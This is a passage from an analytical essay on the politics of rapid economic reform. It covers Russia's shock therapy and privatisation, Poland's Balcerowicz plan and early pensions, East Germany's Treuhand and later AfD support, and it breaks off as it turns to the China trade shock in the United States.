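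Even the benefit cuts, which had caused more hardship and anger than anything else in the program, lasted thirty years. National and Labour governments both kept benefits low until Labour's 2021 budget raised them substantially. The finance minister, Grant Robertson, said he was righting the wrongs of 1991.

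## Russia's price liberalisation and privatisation

New Zealand's reformers worked through a state that could collect taxes and enforce contracts, whereas the Russian government freed most prices on 2 January 1992, a week after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russians then suffered one of the deepest peacetime falls in output and life expectancy on record, and within ten years many preferred a strong leader to democracy. Critics often blame all of this on "shock therapy", but that claim is hard to assess because the economy was already collapsing in 1991 and Russia never carried out much of the program it announced.

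### The package and the case for speed

According to the encyclopedia entry *Shock Therapy*, economists first used the phrase for austerity harsh enough to stop very rapid inflation. After 1989 it came to mean a package for turning a planned economy into a market one. The package had four main parts, which were supposed to help each other work. Free prices bring goods back to the shops, but money has to be tight because inflation continues if the central bank keeps printing it. Open trade exposes state monopolies to imports, which stops them from just raising prices. Fast privatization gives firms owners who lose money if they ignore prices, whereas a state manager can expect a rescue.

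The argument for doing all this at once was mainly political. David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs, American economists who advised Poland and then Russia, wanted governments to act before managers and officials could organize against them, much as Douglas did in New Zealand. Murrell's critique of their approach, *What is Shock Therapy?* (1993), notes that they also expected quick results, with large gains in Russian living standards possible within a few years. Sachs thought a government that privatized slowly would lose whatever it had already gained.

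Yegor Gaidar, the economist who ran Russia's reforms, also had more immediate reasons for moving quickly. By late 1991 the state shops were nearly empty, farms were reluctant to sell grain for rubles, and the government had almost no foreign currency to buy food abroad. A gradual plan would have needed an administration that could still make people deliver goods at official prices.

### What the government did

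In late 1991 the Congress of People's Deputies, Russia's parliament, gave President Boris Yeltsin a free hand over economic policy for a year. In January 1992 Gaidar's team announced that it would free most prices and all imports, cut the budget deficit by 19 percent of national income, tighten credit and privatize most shops and light industry within the year. Murrell considers this more radical than Poland's program, given where Russia started.

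The government also introduced a 28 percent value-added tax immediately, although the International Monetary Fund recommends several years of preparation. Gaidar said he chose this dangerous course because there might never be another chance. In the first quarter, the tax brought in half of what taxpayers owed.

From the start, the government left out important parts of the package. It kept energy prices under control, restricted oil exports and went on licensing many imports. Monetary policy was tight for only a few months. State firms that could no longer get credit kept producing without restructuring and stopped paying each other, until the unpaid bills threatened good firms along with bad ones. This gave directors who had competed for subsidies a common cause, and in June 1992 they formed the Civic Union, a political alliance with trade unions. The government took some of their allies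 into the cabinet and lent freely to industry for the rest of the year. Gaidar lost his post in December.

From October 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles, then about 25 dollars, to exchange for shares. Workers and managers could choose to buy 51 percent of their own firm at a low price, and most did. By June 1994 the government had privatized about 15,000 medium-sized and large firms. Giving insiders control was a kind of compensation that made them less likely to resist, but it went to the people best placed to block the reform, while people outside the firms, such as pensioners, got only the voucher.

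The government then privatised the most valuable firms in late 1995 under a scheme called loans for shares. Short of money, it borrowed from a handful of banks and pledged its shares in oil and metal companies as security. It didn't repay, and the banks ran the auctions of the shares and mostly sold them to their own associates. The bank Menatep got 45 percent of the oil company Yukos this way for $159 million. The banks could not sell the shares until September 1996, after the presidential election, so they needed Yeltsin to win it.

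### What Russians lost, and when

Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, ninefold in 1993 and threefold in 1994. Savings of 1,000 rubles at the start of 1992 had the buying power of 38 rubles by the end of that year, and of a little over one ruble by the end of 1994. Interest made up for very little of this loss. According to official figures, average real wages fell by a third in 1992, and output fell by about 40 percent between 1990 and 1998. *Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) reports that inequality doubled between the late 1980s and 1994, and that the richest fifth's share of income grew by 20 percentage points.

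Some of these losses began before the reforms. Before the failed coup of August 1991, forecasters expected output to fall by 18 percent that year, though the official figure was later about 5 percent. Yeltsin's Russian government and the Soviet government were competing for power, and both sought support by cutting taxes, raising subsidies and easing credit. By the end of 1991 Russia's share of the resulting deficit equalled about 20 percent of national income, and the authorities covered much of it by printing money.

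Household savings had already lost part of their value before Gaidar freed prices in 1992. Soviet households had piled up rubles because there was too little to buy, and freeing prices revealed how little those rubles were worth. Real wages in 1991 were also lower than they looked, since statisticians measured them against official prices at which people often couldn't find the goods. But a family that saw its savings vanish in 1992 had good reason to blame the government that freed prices, even if earlier governments had printed the money. Most of the doubling in inequality came from the way Russia freed prices and sold its firms, so earlier governments can't be blamed for it.

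### Did fast privatization kill people?

Life expectancy in Russia fell by nearly five years between 1989 and 1994, and for men it fell to under 58. Researchers mostly agree that heavy drinking directly caused many of the extra deaths, but they disagree about why people drank so heavily.

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it privatised at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for price and trade liberalisation, changes in income and other differences between countries, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in male death rates, and suggested unemployment as the link. The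 rise was much smaller, and not statistically distinguishable from zero, in countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organisation such as a church or union.

The economists Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, reran the analysis after recalculating which countries were mass privatizers, allowing time for privatization to affect health, and accounting for each country's existing mortality trend. According to the World Bank's *The dubious link between privatization and mortality*, any one of these changes greatly weakened the result, and any two reduced it to zero or reversed it. Earle and Gehlbach also found no sign that privatization had raised mortality across Russia's regions in the early 1990s.

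The dates are also a problem for Stuckler and colleagues. Christopher Gerry, who led another re-analysis, wrote in *The Lancet* that Russia's privatisation program ran from December 1992 to June 1994, so it could have had no effect on deaths in 1992 and little in 1993. But most of the fall in men's life expectancy had happened by the end of 1993. Stuckler told the broadcaster RFE/RL that his critics had got reform dates wrong and engaged in "data torture".

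Earle also questioned the link through unemployment. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, he described a study of nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine inherited from socialism. He and his co-authors tracked firms before and after privatization and compared them with firms still owned by the state. Privatization did not systematically reduce jobs in any of the four countries. In Russia, firms sold to domestic owners kept slightly more workers than they otherwise would have, because their productivity fell by more than their output.

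Later evidence from individual towns supports the hypothesis better. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten of them the state sold at least 90 percent of that employer's shares within two years, while in the other ten it sold less than half. The researchers matched the towns on eight characteristics, including earlier death rates and alcohol poisonings, and asked residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and partners.

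Among 12,086 men, mortality between 1992 and 1998 was 13 percent higher in the fast-privatized towns, with a margin of error from 1 to 26 percent, after allowing for differences in drinking, smoking, education and occupation. The two groups of towns had similar mortality from 1985 to 1991, which is consistent with privatization causing the later difference. Mortality also did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s. However, the study relied on people's memories of events twenty years earlier and covered only ten pairs of towns, which may have differed in some other way.

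About 13 percent of the men in each group of towns were out of work in the 1990s, which fits Earle's results and makes unemployment unlikely to explain the extra deaths. Azarova and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Local governments couldn't afford to replace the housing, clinics and child care that Soviet factories had provided, and the uncertainty may have made people drink more.

Even if the 13 percent estimate is right, fast privatization explains only a small part of the mortality crisis. According to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*, premature deaths among Russian men rose 68 percent, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. If every town had privatized fast, a 13 percent effect would account for roughly a fifth of that increase. This comparison is crude, and privatization may also have done some harm in the slower towns.

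The main rival explanation for the rise in deaths in the early 1990s is the end of an anti-alcohol campaign. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cut vodka production, raised prices and restricted sales. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, estimate that this saved about 400,000 lives a year. Deaths fell most, and later rose most, in the regions that drank the most before the campaign. They infer that many who died in the early 1990s were heavy drinkers whose deaths the campaign had postponed. Similar falls and rises occurred in other western parts of the former Soviet Union, but not in Poland or the Czech Republic, which had no such campaign.

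Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, found that this pattern disappeared when they excluded a group of regions in the Far East, and did not appear in 534 towns in European Russia. However, they chose the group partly by looking for the regions that influenced the result most, which makes its disappearance less surprising. They also note that deaths among people aged 35 to 39 rose by 45 percent between 1988 and 1994 in Hungary, which had no anti-alcohol campaign.

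Even if alcohol caused the deaths, economic policy could be partly to blame, because officials held down the price of vodka while other prices soared. An effect of privatization on deaths also wouldn't show that the whole reform package was harmful. The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* reports *The Economist*'s point that Poland had shock therapy without Russia's rise in deaths. But Poland had repeatedly postponed its mass privatization, so its experience provides little evidence about the part of the package that Stuckler and colleagues blamed.

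### Hellman on the early winners

Most theories of reform, including Douglas's, treat the losers as the main danger. Living standards are expected to fall before they rise, a path economists call a J-curve. If an election comes while they are falling, voters may throw out the reformers and end the reform. On this view, a government should protect itself from the losers until there are enough winners to defend the new system.

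Hellman, a political scientist, argued that in post-communist countries the early winners from reform had done more to obstruct it than the losers. Suppose a well-connected manager can buy oil at home for 5 dollars a barrel, because the state controls the price, and sell it abroad for 20. He makes 15 dollars a barrel as long as he can export freely and the state keeps the domestic price low. So he supports free exports but opposes free energy prices, which would wipe out his profit. Bankers who lent out cheap state credit at market rates opposed tight monetary policy for the same reason. Managers who were stripping their firms' assets did not want courts and shareholders who could stop them. None of these people wanted communism back, but they wanted reform to stop halfway, where their gains were largest, while everyone else suffered inflation, shortages and lost output.

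Hellman tested this against the J-curve by sorting countries according to how far they had freed prices, trade and private business. He left out countries at war.

| Extent of reform | Examples | Fall in output by 1994 | Rise in inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Poland, Hungary, Czech Republic | 19% | 18% |
| High intermediate | Estonia, Lithuania, Bulgaria | 35% | 43% |
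| Low intermediate | Russia | 43% | 53% |
| Slow | Ukraine, Belarus | 28% | 30% |

The advanced reformers lost the least in these early years, and the countries that stopped partway lost the most. This contradicts the J-curve, which implies that the advanced reformers should have lost the most.

The politics did not fit the J-curve either. By the end of 1995, advanced reformers had changed their chief executive more than three times on average, while slower reformers averaged no more than one change. Voters removed reforming governments in six of the eleven countries in the top two groups, yet the new governments kept nearly all the reforms. Hellman found only two declines in reform scores between 1989 and 1994, each from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means fully free. Countries with more political rights also reformed further, with a correlation of 0.78. He concluded that giving losers a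 say had helped reform, because they could restrain the winners.

Hellman acknowledges that his figures are correlations, and something else could have caused both reform and democracy. Poland and Hungary had traded more with the West, had spent less time under communism and expected to join the European Union. When Åslund, Boone and Johnson, whose work Hellman cites, allowed for some differences between countries, they found no link between the extent of reform and the fall in output. *Perils of Polarization*, a later study in the same journal, attributes partial reform to deadlock between communist and anti-communist factions, neither of which could impose a coherent policy.

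The deadlock explanation fits Russia well in 1992 and 1993, when parliament and president were in conflict. Hellman's argument better explains the years after that, when Yeltsin could rule by decree and still let a few banks take the oil companies. It may also apply to the companies that profit first from AI. But Russia is an awkward case for his remedy, because the losers from reform voted in large numbers for the opposition in the parliamentary elections of 1993 and 1995, when parliament had little power over economic policy.

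### Murrell's critique and the defense

Murrell thought the reformers were wrong to believe that experts could design new institutions and that people would respond as soon as incentives changed. In his view, firms and officials act on habits and knowledge built up over years, and formal laws work only when they fit what people already understand. Russian managers had always relied on the state to cover their debts, so tight money in 1992 led to unpaid bills rather than better management. The reformers also set out to destroy the Soviet administration while still relying on it to collect taxes. Murrell preferred to let new private businesses grow first and reform the state firms later, as China did.

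The reformers' defenders reply that Russia never had shock therapy. Econlib's *The Myth of Shock Therapy* points out that Russia stayed in the bottom tenth of an international index of economic freedom until 2002. Sachs says in a Tanner Lecture that Russia adopted the Polish strategy only in modified form. Russia also had inflation of 2,500 percent in one year, which tight money is supposed to prevent.

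Murrell had anticipated this defense. In January 1992 Russia had a president with a free hand, a committed team and no organized opposition, which were the conditions the theory required. If reformers couldn't carry out the program then, he argued, the program itself was at fault. This is a strong reply to the political argument for speed, because moving fast was supposed to prevent opposition but in Russia it united the factory directors within six months. It is a weaker reply to the economic claim that a complete package would have worked better than half of one, which Hellman's comparison gives some support.

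Murrell's alternative, keeping state firms under controlled prices while private firms trade freely, would have been hard to carry out in Russia. It requires a state that can stop goods from leaking between the two sectors. China's Communist Party still had much of that power. In Russia, Hellman's early winners made their fortunes from such leaks.

### From the referendum to the strong state

In October 1991 Yeltsin warned Russians that life would get worse for about six months and promised improvement by the following autumn. The improvement didn't come, but in a referendum in April 1993, after a year of ruinous inflation, 59 percent of voters expressed confidence in him and 53 percent approved of his social and economic policy. Two-thirds wanted early parliamentary elections. Murrell took the result as evidence of a deep desire for change. Many voters seem to have blamed the old system,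 or parliament, for their losses. So a majority can still consent to a painful reform a year after it begins, but that consent may not last.

Yeltsin treated the vote as a mandate. On 21 September 1993 he dissolved parliament, which the constitution did not allow. Parliament named his vice-president acting president, and its supporters attacked the mayor's office and the main television center. On 4 October army tanks shelled the parliament building. By the official count, about 150 people died in the fighting.

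In December voters elected a new parliament and, according to the official results, approved a constitution that gave the president sweeping powers. Vladimir Zhirinovsky's ultranationalist party won the most votes in the party-list ballot:

| Party | Share of party-list vote, December 1993 |
|---|---|
| Liberal Democratic Party (Zhirinovsky) | 22.9% |
| Russia's Choice (Gaidar) | 15.5% |
| Communist Party | 12.4% |

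By 1995 the Communists were the largest party. Yeltsin began the 1996 presidential campaign with support in single figures. The bankers who had gained from loans for shares paid for much of his campaign, and the main television channels favored him. He beat the Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov, by 53.8 to 40.3 percent in the second round. When he resigned at the end of 1999, he handed power to Vladimir Putin, who promised to restore a strong state and won the election of March 2000. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Russians who thought the country should rely on democracy rather than a leader with a strong hand fell from 51 percent in 1991 to 32 percent in 2011.

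Comparison with Russia's neighbors makes it doubtful that the reforms turned Russians against democracy. Latvia's output fell further than Russia's, and its premature male deaths rose almost as steeply, from 1,090 to 1,773 per 100,000 between 1990 and 1994. Latvia stayed democratic and joined the European Union in 2004, though Latvians associated the new system with national independence, while many Russians associated it with losing an empire. Belarus avoided rapid reform, but in 1994 its voters elected Alexander Lukashenko, who dismantled its democracy within a few years.

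Russia also had problems that economic policy did not create. Its Soviet-era constitution let both president and parliament claim supreme authority, so a clash was likely even without price reform. War in Chechnya, violent crime and terrorist bombings in 1999 made voters more willing to trust Vladimir Putin, a former security officer. His popularity then grew as the economy recovered with help from a cheaper ruble and higher oil prices.

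The reforms probably still contributed to Russia's move away from democracy. Anger over inflation and lost savings helped Zhirinovsky and the Communists, and the fight with parliament was largely about economic policy. But Yeltsin, the president who introduced the reforms, took the biggest step away from democracy in the 1990s, and his new constitution gave the presidency more power. In contrast, New Zealand's angry voters had just chosen an electoral system that made it harder for a single party to govern alone. Loans for shares then gave Russia's richest businessmen a stake in keeping Yeltsin in power. Across the post-communist countries, presidents gained the most power where wealth had changed hands quickly and parties were fragmented.

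Putin used those powers against some of the early winners without undoing the reforms. He kept prices free, cut income tax to a flat 13 percent and left most privatized firms with their owners. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had built Menatep and owned much of Yukos. A state oil company soon acquired Yukos's main production unit.

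## Poland and East Germany: rapid reform with compensation

Russians outside the privatized firms got little for their losses beyond a voucher. Poland and East Germany opened their economies just as fast but spent heavily on the people who lost. That money was not enough to keep the public's consent. Polish voters voted the reformers out of office but kept their reforms. East Germany received far more than Poland, yet many East Germans still resent the terms of reunification after more than thirty years of transfers from the west.

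### Poland's window of opportunity

Tadeusz Mazowiecki became prime minister in 1989, leading the first noncommunist government in Eastern Europe since the Second World War. His finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, was an economist who had advised Solidarity, the trade union movement that had forced the communists to share power. Prices rose by more than 50 percent in October 1989 alone. On 1 January 1990 Balcerowicz freed about nine-tenths of prices, cut subsidies, raised interest rates steeply and opened foreign trade. He also fixed the currency, the zloty, at 9,500 to the dollar, let firms exchange it freely to pay for imports, and heavily taxed state firms that raised wages faster than he allowed.

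Solidarity had not asked voters to approve these reforms. It won the partly free election of June 1989 after an agreement with the communists that included a promise to index wages to prices. Balcerowicz still thought reform was possible because of what he called "extraordinary politics", a short period after a regime falls when people accept sacrifices they would normally resist, the old elite has lost its authority, and new parties and lobbies have not yet organized. In an interview with Wellisz in *Window of Opportunity*, he recalled how he tried to use this period before it ended.

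Roger Douglas also argued for speed in New Zealand, but he recommended it to any government with organized opponents. Balcerowicz's argument applies only after a collapse, when most people already want to leave the old system, so it doesn't support rushing through a change in ordinary times.

The window closed within a year. When Mazowiecki ran for president in November 1990, he got fewer votes than Stanislaw Tyminski, whom The National Interest's *The Hour of the Demagogue* describes as an almost unknown Peruvian-Canadian businessman and spiritualist. Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, won. Official figures show what Poles were going through at the time:

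| Year | Change in output | Unemployment at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −11.6% | 6.5% |
| 1991 | −7.0% | 12.2% |
| 1992 | +2.6% | 14.3% |
| 1993 | +3.8% | 16.4% |
| 1994 | +5.2% | 16.0% |
| 1995 | +7.0% | 14.9% |

Poland's output began to recover in 1992 and by about 1996 had returned to its 1989 level, sooner than in any other post-communist country. But unemployment kept rising for two years after the recovery began, so when Poles voted in 1993, the economy was growing but more people were out of work than ever.

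Economists disagree about how much credit Balcerowicz deserves for the recovery. *Balcerowicz*, a summary from the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, quotes his own finding that countries with more extensive reforms had better growth, lower inflation and a smaller rise in earnings inequality. Hellman's comparison of post-communist countries is consistent with that finding. Murrell agrees that Poland made great progress but sees little reason to credit shock therapy, because the Polish reformers, unlike the Russians, were willing to build on what already existed. Poland had private farms and thousands of small private firms before 1989.

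### Voters remove the reformers but keep the reforms

In May 1993, after a dispute over public-sector pay, Solidarity's members of parliament proposed a vote of no confidence in a government led by former Solidarity politicians. The motion passed by one vote. In the September election, the successors of the communist party won 20 percent of the vote, and the Peasant Party, once the communists' junior partner, won 15 percent. Together they took 303 of the 460 seats because more than a third of voters had chosen parties that fell short of a new 5 percent threshold. Two months later, New Zealanders voted to abandon an electoral system that regularly gave one party most of the seats with less than half the vote.

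The new government slowed privatization and was more generous with pensions, but it kept free prices, open trade and the convertible currency, and it applied to join the European Union. Linz and Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, argue that, contrary to the common view, poor economic results do not quickly destroy support for a new democracy. Poland's experience supports their argument, because people who were angry about unemployment could vote for an opposition, which won and took power without a crisis.

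### Pensions that divided the losers

In *Divide and Pacify* (2006), the political scientist Pieter Vanhuysse asks why workers in Poland and Hungary did not protest more. They had lost secure jobs, and in Poland they had recently brought down a government through strikes. He argues that governments moved many of the people most likely to protest out of the labor force before they could act together. Between 1989 and 1996, the number of people on old-age pensions in Poland rose by almost half and the number on disability pensions by about a fifth. These numbers rose faster than aging or illness could explain because officials were letting workers in their fifties, and some in their forties, retire early.

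Suppose a steelworks with 5,000 workers has to lose 2,000 of them. If all 2,000 become unemployed on the same day, they know each other, share a grievance and can block the gates. If 1,000 take early retirement, 500 get disability pensions and 500 register as unemployed, the three groups depend on different benefits and compete for the same budget. The 3,000 who remain pay higher contributions to support them. A pensioner can also earn a little on the side, and he might lose that income if he draws attention to himself. He can no longer strike, but he can still vote. Vanhuysse thinks these policies moved anger from street protests to elections, where new democracies could cope with it more easily.

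The pensions may not be the only reason protest was limited. In *Shaping a New Politics in Poland*, Ost (1991) described civil society after communism as weak, a legacy of the old system, which suggests that many people who lost out from the reforms would have struggled to organize anyway. Poland was not especially quiet either, since large strikes broke out in 1992 and 1993. It is also hard to show that ministers meant to divide anyone. Early retirement has an obvious humane purpose, and factory managers liked it because it let them cut jobs without dismissing people.

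Poland's spending on pensions rose from about 7 percent of national income in 1989 to about 15 percent in 1994. Employers and workers paid for much of this through contributions of 45 percent of wages, which made it more expensive to hire the unemployed. So Poland compensated older workers partly at the expense of younger ones, who had less chance of finding a job. That may have made political sense, because older people vote more and young people could emigrate.

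### Why stages are easier to approve

Pensions reduce people's losses from a reform. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) analyzes another way to win consent, which is to let people stop a reform if it goes badly.

Take a reform with two parts, such as freeing prices and then selling state firms. Nobody knows whether the whole package will succeed, and voters think the chances are even. If it succeeds, each voter gains 10, and if it fails, each loses 12. Undoing the whole package would cost 14, so voters who find that it has failed will put up with the loss of 12. A big bang is therefore worth

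(10 − 12) / 2 = −1

and voters reject it.

Now let the government carry out only the first part and suppose that people can see from it whether the package will work. The delay costs each voter 1, so success is now worth 9 and failure −13. Undoing the first part alone costs 3. If the signs are good, voters go on and gain 9. If they are bad, voters turn back and lose 3. The staged reform is worth

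(9 − 3) / 2 = +3

and voters accept it. They would accept it whenever they thought the chance of success was above 25 percent, whereas a big bang needs a chance of about 55 percent.

Reformers often worry that voters will stop a reform halfway. Dewatripont and Roland argue that the parts of a reform usually depend on one another, so half of it is worse than either going on or going back. If stopping halfway leaves each voter worse off by 4, nobody chooses it. This argument fails where a few people profit from the halfway point and can keep the country there, as Hellman thought happened in Russia. Reforming in stages also helps only if voters learn something from the first stage. Otherwise, they would expect a payoff of (9 − 13) / 2 = −2 and refuse to start.

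A big bang has an advantage for a government that can impose it without asking voters, because once it is in place, even voters who regret it will not accept a loss of 14 to escape a loss of 12. This may partly explain why Poland's former communists kept the main reforms, although the reforms were also starting to work by then.

Poland freed prices and trade at once but sold its large firms over many years, and each sale usually needed the agreement of the firm's elected workers' council. Lipton and Sachs had wanted to remove the councils' rights and complete most privatization within four years. East Germany carried out a full big bang, which no later vote could undo without dividing the country again.

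### Currency union and the Treuhand

East Germans did vote for rapid change. In their first free election, in March 1990, an alliance led by the Christian Democrats, the party of the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, won 48 percent of the vote on a promise of quick unification. Kohl spoke of "flourishing landscapes" within three to five years. In the terms of the example, voters put the chance of success well above 55 percent. Their government had a clearer mandate than Douglas, Gaidar or Balcerowicz had, but voters gave it expecting prosperity, not sacrifice.

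On 1 July 1990 the West German mark replaced the East German one. Wages and pensions converted at one to one, as did a limited amount of each person's savings. Before the currency union the rate had been about four East German marks to one West German mark. A worker earning 1,200 East German marks a month had cost the equivalent of 300 West German marks and now cost 1,200. Most East German firms used old machinery and far more labor than their competitors, so they could not pay such wages and remain competitive. Economists had warned that this would happen, but the government went ahead, partly to show its commitment to unity and partly because East Germans were moving west in large numbers. *The Travails of Unification* also points to a commitment to raise eastern wages close to western levels, which made the problem worse. Firms lost their customers in the Soviet bloc at around the same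 time.

On the same day, a public agency, the Treuhandanstalt (Treuhand), began to sell the state's firms. It started with about 8,500 and, after splitting some of them up, handled around 12,000 in total. The firms employed about 4 million people. *Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash* (Hager, Hennicke and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Treuhand sold 57 percent of the firms, returned 15 percent to owners whom the Nazis or the communists had expropriated, and closed 28 percent. The Treuhand had finished by the end of 1994, with losses of more than 200 billion marks.

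*Trust we lost* (Kellermann 2022) reports that between 2.5 and 3 million of East Germany's 8.5 million workers lost their jobs. Unemployment rose from almost nothing in 1989 to 15.7 percent in 1994. Output also fell steeply in Poland, where state firms shed workers over several years. In East Germany, a single agency under the finance ministry in Bonn visibly decided which firms would survive.

People protested from the start, including about 60,000 in March 1991. On 1 April, someone shot and killed the Treuhand's president, Detlev Rohwedder, at his home. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, claimed responsibility, but the police never solved the case. The best-known dispute was over a potash mine in Bischofferode with about 1,000 workers. The Treuhand merged the mine with a western competitor based 30 kilometers away, which then closed it. The miners believed the buyer wanted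 to get rid of a rival. They occupied the mine in 1993 and went on hunger strike for 81 days, without success.

### Why the transfers did not end the resentment

Western Germany paid on a scale no other post-communist country could match. Estimates of the net transfer over the first 25 years run from about 1.5 to 2 trillion euros. East Germans got western unemployment insurance, retraining, publicly funded jobs and much higher pensions. The state also used early retirement, the method Vanhuysse describes in Poland, and more than 800,000 older East Germans had taken it by 1993. By 2018 easterners' assets had grown 75 percent since the turn of the century and their life expectancy had risen seven years since reunification, according to a newspaper article quoted by the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, a left-wing think tank.

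East Germans received compensation, but West German investors bought 51 percent of the firms, including most of the largest and most productive. East Germans could buy a firm only if its managers raised the money, which few could do after forty years without private capital. About 3,000 such buyouts succeeded, mostly of small firms. In Greifswald, a bank had approved a loan for the director and technical manager of a meat company to buy it, but the Treuhand sold the company to a western investor. In a 1994 survey that Hager and colleagues cite, 63 percent of East Germans agreed that West Germans had conquered the East in a "colonial style", and 86 percent thought that the East served mainly as a market for western goods.

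Hager and colleagues tested whether resentment of outside owners affected votes. They studied 1,438 municipalities where the Treuhand had at least one firm and compared how support for the Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS), the renamed communist party, changed between 1990 and 1998. In 1994, the party gained about 1.5 percentage points more where the Treuhand had sold every firm than where it had returned every firm to former owners. Closures had a similar effect. The difference disappeared by the 1998 election.

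That is a small part of the party's recovery, since its share of the eastern vote rose from 11 to almost 20 percent between 1990 and 1994. Sales to a firm's own managers had no measurable effect on the vote, and other sales had about as large an effect where few jobs disappeared as where many did. This suggests that people objected to who got the firms as well as to losing work, much as we would expect from Rodrik's example of Harry and John. But the evidence on buyouts is weaker than it looks, because managers mostly bought small firms, and the sale of a small firm may anger few people whoever buys it.

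Easterners also lost status in ways that transfers could not make up for. The government in Bonn considered former East German leaders unqualified, and westerners filled many senior posts. Easterners are about a fifth of Germany's population, but they held only one in eight of the top jobs in government, business, universities, the media and the armed forces, according to a 2023 study cited in New Lines Magazine's *The phantom far right menace in Germany's east*.

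### From the Treuhand to the AfD

In September 2026 the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8 percent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state of about 2.1 million people. Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) reports that on 8 December the state parliament elected the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, as premier, the first from a far-right party since the Second World War. AfD politicians often blame the Treuhand for the East's problems, but there is only weak evidence of a direct link between the closures and the party's success.

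In the most detailed study, Kellermann used a long-running household survey to compare East Germans who lost their jobs through layoffs or closures between July 1990 and December 1994 with those who did not, allowing for age, education, income and later unemployment. In the following decades, those who lost their jobs were 7 percentage points less likely to say that people can generally be trusted, about 3 points less likely to be interested in politics, and 3 points more likely to support no party. They were also 2 points more likely to support a party on the far left or far right. West Germans who lost jobs in the same years showed no such changes.

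The survey did not cover East Germans before 1990, so the two groups may already have differed. To address this, Kellermann followed individuals from 1991 to 1995 and found that losing a job reduced their interest in politics but did not make them more likely to support a radical party. She therefore has fairly good evidence that job losses caused people to withdraw from politics, but not that job losses radicalized them.

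Kellermann also compared election results from 1994 to 2021 across East German municipalities. Where job losses in Treuhand firms were higher by 10 percent of the 1990 population, the far left's vote share was about 1.6 points higher, but the far right's was 0.4 points lower. If closures had directly increased support for the AfD, the far right's share should have been higher in those places. The far-right estimate may be misleading, though, because she adjusts for current unemployment, age and migration. If a factory closure made young people leave, and their departure later raised the town's AfD vote, her adjustment would remove part of that effect.

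Some evidence supports such an indirect link. In a commentary on the election, João Ferreira Dias cites a study of more than 1,400 eastern municipalities, in which Höhne, Kölzer and Träger found more support for the AfD where the population had shrunk most since reunification. Saxony-Anhalt has lost about a quarter of its people. This is a correlation, and the study did not measure the Treuhand's part in the decline.

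Criticism of reunification has also shifted from the left to the right. Surveys in AlphaGalileo's *Criticism of German Reunification Has Shifted Politically* show that left-wing East Germans were much more sceptical than right-wing ones in 1991, but that the right was more sceptical by 2023. The shift began before the AfD existed. According to Dias, many young AfD voters never experienced the Treuhand and support the party because of a stable attachment to it, which is closely tied to hostility to immigrants. Pickel and Pickel (2026), in *The Election of the AfD and the Collective Identity of East Germans*, analyzed a 2023 survey in Saxony and found that support for the party was linked to a sense that the East as a whole is disadvantaged, but mostly not to people's own bad experiences.

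The AfD's support can also be explained without the Treuhand. Attitudes to immigration predict it better than poverty does, although foreigners make up only 7.9 percent of Saxony-Anhalt's population against 14.9 percent nationally, according to Chatham House's *The AfD's victory in Saxony-Anhalt marks a turning point for Germany* (2026). The party also doubled its national vote in 2025, with large gains in the west. openDemocracy's *Germany's far right surge is not just about the east* links this to years of stagnation and lost purchasing power. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the Treuhand left people with a story about outsiders deciding their fate, which the AfD could later attach to other grievances. The party chose whom to blame, mainly immigrants and the established parties.

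### Money, voice and status

Poland and East Germany differed too much for a clean comparison, but their experience suggests that compensation is better at preventing unrest than at winning agreement. Pensions and transfers prevented destitution and probably reduced strikes, but they had little effect on whether people thought the reforms were fair. East Germans received much more than Poles and ended up more resentful of how the change had happened.

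Part of the reason may be whom people compared themselves with. Poles could compare their lives with the shortages of 1989, or with Russia or Ukraine, and see progress. East Germans compared themselves with West Germans, who shared their currency, laws and passports. After thirty years, eastern output per head was still only 70 to 80 percent of the western level. Receiving transfers also reminds people that the other part of the country is paying.

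Poles also had more say than East Germans. Workers' councils could hold up the sale of their own firms, employees could buy some of the shares at half price, and a national majority could replace the government. East Germans could vote too, but western voters outnumbered them four to one. A collapse in the Christian Democrats' eastern support helped end Kohl's chancellorship in 1998, almost four years after the Treuhand closed.

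Poland's early settlement eventually ended. In 2015, after more than twenty years of uninterrupted growth, the populist Law and Justice party won a majority by attacking the elites who had managed the transition and promising child benefits and a lower retirement age. It paid the benefits, kept free prices and open trade, and brought the constitutional court under its control.

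## The China shock in the United States

Economists call the surge in Chinese imports to the United States in the 2000s the China shock, and they have measured its effects on jobs and votes in unusual detail. American factory workers who lost their jobs to these imports got far less help than the workers displaced by Poland's reforms, many of whom received early pensions, or East Germans, who received western benefits. The American workers were a small share of a rich country's workforce, and for years their losses had little visible effect on national politics. But in 2018 the United States abandoned a trade policy that leaders of both main parties had supported for decades.

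### What changed in 2001

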